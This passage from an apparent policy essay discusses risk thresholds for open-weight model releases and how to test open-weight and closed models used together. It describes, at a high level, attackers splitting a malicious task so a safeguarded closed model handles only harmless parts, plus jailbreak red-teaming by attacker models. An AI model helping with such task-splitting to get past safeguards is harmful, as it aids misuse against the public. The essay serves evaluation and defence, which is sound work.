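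Williams and colleagues compare this situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its precautions would not have saved the worker, because the other four would still have caused the cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold every mine liable. By this analogy, marginal risk seems to be a poor measure of blame, even if it correctly predicts what one company could have prevented.

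One could divide responsibility more evenly by averaging each model's contribution over the possible orders of release, a method economists call the Shapley value. Of the 63 points in the example, about 34.5 would go to the open-weight model and about 28.5 to the closed model. This may be fairer, but it is less useful for deciding on a release, because a developer can prevent only the increase that its own model would cause, given what attackers already have.

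The order of release also matters because a closed provider can restrict its service if a new open-weight model makes that service more dangerous, while an open-weight developer can't withdraw published weights. Open-weight developers therefore have more reason to estimate risk against future baselines as well as current ones.

Similar reasoning applies when a company weakens its safeguards because a competitor has done so. According to Williams and colleagues, this leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions doubtful and the third unlikely, citing Jones and colleagues for the third.

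### How small steps add up

Small increases can add up to a very large total. Suppose five companies release open-weight models one after another. On the same two-part task, every model completes the hard, harmless part 10% of the time, but each is somewhat better than the last at the malicious part. The closed model still completes the hard part 90% of the time.

| Release | Success on the malicious part | Open-weight model alone | With the closed model |
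|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 20% | 2% | 18% |
| First | 35% | 3.5% | 31.5% |
| Second | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Third | 65% | 6.5% | 58.5% |
| Fourth | 80% | 8% | 72% |
| Fifth | 95% | 9.5% | 85.5% |

A developer that tests its model alone and compares it with the best earlier open-weight model will find an increase of 1.5 points for each release. All five releases would pass under a rule that allows up to 2 points per release. But each release adds 13.5 points to what attackers can do with the closed model, and together they add 67.5.

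Risk can accumulate across releases even without combinations. If every release adds the permitted 2 percentage points, 25 releases raise attackers' success rate from 2% to 52%. A rule that allows each model to be 10% more dangerous than the last, in relative terms, has a similar problem, since 25 releases would raise the rate from 2% to almost 22%.

Measurement error can also hide a cumulative increase in risk when each release is compared only with earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide on some tests. If a test can't detect an increase of less than 5 points, ten releases that each add 4 points could each appear to add nothing, even though together they add 40.

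The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk can add up across successive models even if each increase is acceptable on its own. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about open-weight releases. They recommend also considering absolute risk, so that a series of models doesn't reach a dangerous level without any one of them causing a noticeable increase.

*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, makes a harsher criticism. It compares AI developers to laboratories that do dangerous virus research, and argues that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic should not excuse itself by pointing to the others. With ten such laboratories, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month would be about 9.6%, and closing one would reduce it by less than one percentage point.

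One commenter replied that there are only about three to ten leading developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. *marginal risk is bs* counters with an example of three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk. The first two together bring the total to 96%, and the third raises it to 99.2%. The third developer's marginal contribution is 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total, even though its risk alone would be 80%. The example concerns developers causing a disaster independently, so it doesn't describe attackers who need two models, but it shows how a high baseline can make a very risky project look almost safe.

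### Absolute limits

An absolute limit restricts the total risk instead of the increase from each release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator can't justify exceeding the upper limit by showing that a plant is only slightly riskier than another one.

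*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how an AI company could use two such limits. The company would never accept a risk above the upper limit and would need no further precautions below the lower one. Between the two, it could proceed only after taking measures such as reducing the risk as far as possible or notifying a regulator. Tse and colleagues use a similar system for open weights, with full release in the green zone, restricted or staged release in the yellow and no release in the red. A model belongs in the green zone only if its risk stays broadly acceptable after someone has removed its refusals or fine-tuned it for harm.

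In the example of five releases, suppose attackers must not succeed more than 30% of the time with any combination. Attackers who combine the existing open-weight model with the closed model succeed 18% of the time, which is within the limit. The first new release would raise that rate to 31.5%, so its developer could not release it, even though it would easily have passed the 2-point rule.

Under an absolute limit, the outcome still depends on release order. With the original pair, a 30% limit would allow whichever model came first and block the second, because only the second release takes attackers to 63%. If the second is a closed model that refuses every malicious request, its provider could reasonably object that the open-weight developer should bear some of the burden.

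Absolute limits on risk are also hard to set. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophic misuse is rare and depends heavily on circumstances, so it is easier to judge which of two models is more dangerous than to quantify the risk of either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most companies use limits on what a model can do as a substitute for limits on risk.

A more basic objection is that one developer can't control the total risk. If other companies have already exceeded the limit, withholding one more model may not make anyone safer, and it deprives defenders and other users of the benefits. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic used this reasoning to justify possibly lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It said it would also acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. The objection is sensible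 when the new model would add nothing, but it is much weaker when attackers can combine models, because the company then has to show that its model adds nothing when combined with any of the systems already available.

Relative tests also have a precedent in European transport regulation, where a common principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk need not rise, whereas a new open-weight model leaves its predecessors available to anyone who has copies of them.

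Some proposals therefore apply a relative test to each release and an absolute limit to their combined risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether to change the threshold in light of the cumulative trend. Thinking Machines Lab called a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use.

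DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 combines relative and absolute tests more formally. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, the company compares each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models. Permission to offer a model as a service doesn't automatically include permission to publish its weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three levels:

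| Level | Ability in a given area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis against fixed "red lines", strict precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

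DeepSeek tests candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service. It also ignores general rankings and assigns a separate risk level to each area, such as cyberattacks or biology, according to the Beijing News report *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026). This prevents a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking from receiving a low risk level for hacking.

The boundaries between the levels move as other companies release better models, so a model that counts as L2 today could count as L1 next year without changing. The red lines are supposed to stay fixed, but the additional analysis against them begins only at L2. An L1 model could still add risk, even though it is weaker than an existing open-weight model in the same area. It could score lower on cyberattacks as a whole but be the best available model for one malicious step, and a closed model might be able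 to do the other steps.

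## Testing a model together with the systems an attacker would add

A test of one model measures how often that model completes a set of tasks with certain tools and a certain amount of effort. If it completes a dangerous task, attackers who combine it with other systems can do at least as well. A failure is much less informative, because it shows only that this version of the model was not enough by itself under those conditions. The model might still supply what an attacker's other systems lack.

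A test before release also covers only the developer's version of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that nobody has to evaluate the modified copies that follow, and that the original developer doesn't know which tools people will connect to them.

Ruling out danger is difficult even for a single model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Testing a model together with other systems can't rule out danger either, but it can estimate how much a particular addition raises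 an attacker's chance of success.

### Designing the test

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer may want to know how much attackers would gain by pairing the model with a closed one. The tester starts by describing the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The tester should fix these in advance, much as medical researchers register a plan for analysing a trial. Otherwise, someone who gets an alarming result could decide afterwards that no realistic attacker has that much time or hardware.

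The next step is to choose tasks that the closed model refuses and the open-weight model fails. Some of those failures will be bad luck, because a model that solves a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵). The open-weight model will therefore do better in a second round even without help, so the tester has to run it alone again on the selected tasks instead of assuming a score of zero. The number of candidate tasks dropped also matters, because a large gain on a few selected tasks may be a small gain across all the candidates.

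The closed model should run with its ordinary safeguards, since that is the version most attackers can get. The open-weight model should be uncensored, so that the tester doesn't mistake a drop in refusals for added skill. All the models should have the same search tools and scaffold unless the tester is measuring the effect of changing them. If a model grades the results, it should not be one of the models under test. Jones and colleagues did not assess GPT-4, their grader, because models can be biased towards their own answers.

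The tester also has to set how much effort the attacker can make. Wei and colleagues recommend a budget of computing power that covers both preparation and the attack itself. They found that developers had allowed for much less in the tests they reported. OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at a task in its tests of o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30, but neither company's tests allowed the attacker to refine the instructions after a failure, retrain the model or redesign the scaffold.

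When an open-weight model is tested with a closed one, money may be a more practical limit than computing power, because an outsider can't see how much computing power the closed model uses. The pair should get the same total budget as a single model. If a model solves 20% of the tasks in one attempt, a second independent attempt raises this to 36%. A tester who gave the pair twice the money could credit the closed model with a gain of 16 percentage points that came from the extra spending.

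The tester then runs each model alone, has one model do all the subtasks, and runs the combination. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| System | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Closed model, whole task | 1 |
| Closed model, all subtasks | 4 |
| Open-weight model, whole task | 12 |
| Open-weight model, all subtasks | 18 |
| Open-weight model with a second open-weight model | 24 |
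| Open-weight model with the closed model | 41 |

The open-weight model solves 29 more tasks with the closed model than alone. Splitting the task accounts for 6 of these, adding an open-weight partner for another 6, and replacing that partner with the closed model for the other 17. Jones and colleagues did not pair two open-weight models, but this comparison is worth adding because an attacker could run both privately.

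The 17-task difference needs a margin of error, which the tester can calculate by comparing the two pairs task by task, since both attempted the same tasks. Suppose the pair with the closed model solves 22 tasks that the other pair misses, and misses 5 that the other pair solves. The standard error is then 4.9 points, and the 95% range is about 7 to 27. Treating the last two rows as independent samples would give a standard error of about 6.5 points and a wider range, roughly 4 to 30.

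The tester must also decide whether people will operate the models. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 83.1% of participants with models tried to verify the answers, but the best models alone still often did better than the participants. A trial with novices can therefore understate what an automated combination could do. But an automated test can't show whether a person could carry out the instructions in a laboratory.

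A small gain doesn't prove that a combination is harmless, because the tester may have divided the work poorly. Jones and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. They suggest that attackers could do better by having the weak model act as an agent that calls the strong one repeatedly, or by training the weak model to use the strong one more effectively.

### How many combinations are there?

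Suppose attackers can choose from four open-weight models, five closed models and three scaffolds, and can add web search, a specialist tool, both or neither. If they use one model of each kind, there are

4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations

Running each one on 100 tasks would take 24,000 runs. At $50 per run, that would cost $1.2 million.

If attackers can use any group of the nine models, there are 511 groups and 6,132 combinations. These counts don't include the different ways to divide a task among the models. A task with six parts can be divided among nine models in 9⁶, or 531,441, ways.

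Real experiments also grow large quickly. Jones and colleagues' flawed-program experiment used 12,000 programs to measure only 40 success rates, each based on 300 cases.

A developer that wants to test only its own open-weight model needs to run 60 of the 240 combinations. But calculating the model's marginal risk also requires results from the other 180, to establish the best that attackers can do without the model. Every developer would need largely the same baseline, so it would be wasteful for each to measure it separately.

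Testers can reduce the number of runs, but every shortcut can miss something. They could leave out models that score poorly alone, but in the flawed-program experiment this might have led them to drop Mistral 7B and keep Mixtral, which scored slightly higher alone but did worse with a partner. They could measure each model on each part of the task and multiply the results, but this wouldn't detect that some models are bad at using help. They could also use only one scaffold, but a model that does badly in one may do well in another.

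A more flexible method is to try all 240 combinations on ten tasks and then run the best 20 on 100 new ones. That takes 4,400 runs instead of 24,000. But a combination that solves 20% of tasks has an 11% chance of solving none of the first ten, so the tester might discard it.

In the second round, the tester should check the winning combination on new tasks that played no part in choosing it, because its first-round score can overstate the risk. If 20 combinations all have a true success rate of 20%, the best of them will score about 27% or 28% on a set of 100 tasks by chance.

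To check for mistakes in the other direction, the tester could fully test a random sample of the discarded combinations. If none of 20 sampled combinations beats the best one already found, that is reassuring, but it is still statistically consistent with almost 30 of the 220 discarded combinations being better.

### When to test again

A combination test can go out of date even if the model being tested doesn't change. In the example above, one new closed model adds 48 combinations and one new scaffold adds 80. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing for as long as a model is in use.

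The available models can change during a test. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and they added it because a real attacker would have had access to it. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. A more capable new model could have made the early and late results hard to combine.

Closed models can also change without a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures published at launch. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and by the end of the month had added an appendix about always-on agents that run on Astra. Attackers may likewise get a new scaffold for an existing model within weeks.

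Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after a material change in a model's training data, later training, architecture, tool use or agent abilities, or way of release. These triggers all concern the developer's own model. For combinations, developers would need to add outside events:

- a new closed model that is much better at the harmless part of the task
- a better scaffold or specialist tool
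- weaker refusals or looser access rules at a closed provider
- a large fall in the cost of running either model
- a recorded attack that used the model with another system

Repeating the full test for each major new closed model would be too expensive, but a developer could calculate a threshold before release. Suppose its open-weight model succeeds at the malicious part of a task 70% of the time, and the developer wants no combination of models to complete the whole task more than 50% of the time. Combining it with a closed model that succeeds at the harmless part more than about 71% of the time (50 / 70) would exceed that limit. The developer could test each major new closed model on only the harmless part, and repeat the full test if one came close to 71%. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and fit together, so it can help the developer decide when to repeat the full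 test but can't replace it.

Retesting a released model is useful only if somebody can act on the result, and the developer can't recall the weights. Tse and colleagues write that if a released model turns out to be unacceptably risky, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. A closed provider could watch more closely for requests for the kind of help the model needs, hosting sites could remove uncensored copies, and defenders could prepare for the attacks the model makes easier.

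It is therefore better to find a dangerous combination before the weights are public. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and offered the model through its service, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations were complete. A staged release like this gives the developer time to test combinations while it can still withhold the weights.

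### What developers and governments test now

Most developers of open-weight models have not yet tested them in combination with other systems. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that testing under malicious fine-tuning is still uncommon, and that researchers don't know how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

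Tse and colleagues' framework calls for much more evaluation than developers usually do, including worst-case tests, comparisons with existing models, and audits with full access to the weights. But it does not propose testing an open-weight model and a closed one used together, which is different from comparing them.

Closed-model developers use several models in some safety tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had other models write jailbreaks, including one attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. In another test, attackers could adapt over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. These are good tests of refusals, but the attacking models try to get Astra to do something it should refuse. An attacker who splits up a task would ask Astra only for the parts it wouldn't refuse.

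AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed models by testing each model separately, with the closed models' safeguards off. Their comparison therefore can't show how much using Kimi K3 together with a closed model would help an attacker when the closed model's safeguards are on.

Zhang and colleagues came closer in a trial with people. They let novices use models from several companies, partly because earlier trials had tested one model at a time, and they cite Jones and colleagues on the risk of combining models. But the trial had no group limited to one model, so they could not measure the gain from combining several.

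The experiments by Jones, Brown, Russinovich and their colleagues come closest to testing a model together with the systems an attacker would add. No developer or government appears to have required such a test before a model's release.

### Should a developer answer for other companies' models?

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that safety depends mostly on the setting in which people use a model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email can be an ordinary message asking someone to open a link to a malicious page, and a model can write that email without being given the page's contents. A model would have to refuse to write emails to guarantee that it never helped with phishing. Jones and colleagues make a similar argument about combinations of models, where the missing context includes how other models will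 use an answer.

A practical objection to judging a model by everything people might combine it with is that a developer can't control other companies' products. Almost any useful model could also contribute to some harmful project. If that possibility made a model unsafe, a good programming assistant or a search engine would be unsafe too.

A 2026 commentary from CTC at West Point, a counter-terrorism research centre at the US military academy, gives a reason to concentrate on the developer's own model. It argues that guardrails are the fairest basis for judging a model, because developers can test and improve them between releases. It also questions whether developers should release a model that has dangerous abilities and weak guardrails. Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or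 the setting where people use it, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that any model can be misused, so they think testers should stop asking whether it can and instead find out what attackers are becoming able to do. This would give defenders time to prepare. For phishing, the best defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

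Combination tests can also answer part of the practical objection, because they measure how much a model adds. A useful model would fail only if it substantially increased what attackers could do. This standard is workable for release decisions, but like any test of marginal risk, it favours a developer whose rival has already released a similar model.

A developer could reply that even a large increase is not its fault if another company's model does the malicious part. Wei and colleagues had a related concern about blame when they excluded outside help from their tests. This concern is a good reason to report results for each model alone as well as for the combination, but a weaker reason not to test the combination, because it is useful to know how much harm two models make possible together even if people disagree about which company to blame.

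Developers may also be legally responsible for more than the model they release. Wei and colleagues note that American courts may require developers to consider modifications they could have foreseen. A vetoed California bill, SB-1047, would have covered versions of a model that other people had fine-tuned using computing power below a set limit. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice treats someone who modifies a model as its provider if the changes are significant enough. That rule seems not to cover combinations, since an attacker can connect two models without modifying either.

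Foreseeability would also be a reasonable limit on a company's responsibility for combinations. On the day of release, an open-weight developer can know which closed models are available and test the most likely pairs. It can't test combinations with systems that don't exist yet, but it can leave a safety margin for them. A closed provider's responsibility continues after release because it can still change its service when a new open-weight model comes out. For either company, having tested only its own model is a poor excuse for missing an obvious combination.

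### Who could run the tests?

Developers know their own models best and can test them before anyone else has access. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers have little reason to look hard for this kind of misuse. If a developer finds that its model produces dangerous text, it can train the model to refuse. If it finds that its model's harmless answers make another company's model much better at hacking, it may have no good fix and would have to admit that it knew about the problem when it released the model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend that third parties lead such tests.

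Third parties can have interests of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that, until recently, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups funded by a small number of effective altruism organisations. Publishing the test design and all the results, including those for combinations that showed no gain, would make it easier to notice a biased choice of tasks or partner systems.

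A government institute such as AISI, which already has suitable cyber ranges, is probably the best candidate to measure the shared baseline. It would need permission from closed providers to send the subtasks through ordinary accounts with safeguards on, because a provider might otherwise ban the testers partway through. The providers would also have to treat these accounts like any others, or the test would no longer show what an attacker could get.

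No institute could test everything people share online. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for infrastructure to evaluate thousands of open-weight models, but warns that this is difficult because there are so many, their designs differ and new ones keep appearing. Tests that include fine-tuning are especially expensive. An institute could start with the few open-weight models that are best at each malicious subtask and skip most of the near-identical copies.

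Publishing a full ranking of pairs would help developers check the results but would also tell attackers which models to use together. The institute could instead publish the size of the gain and its margin of error, and give the names of the best pairs only to the companies that can act on them.
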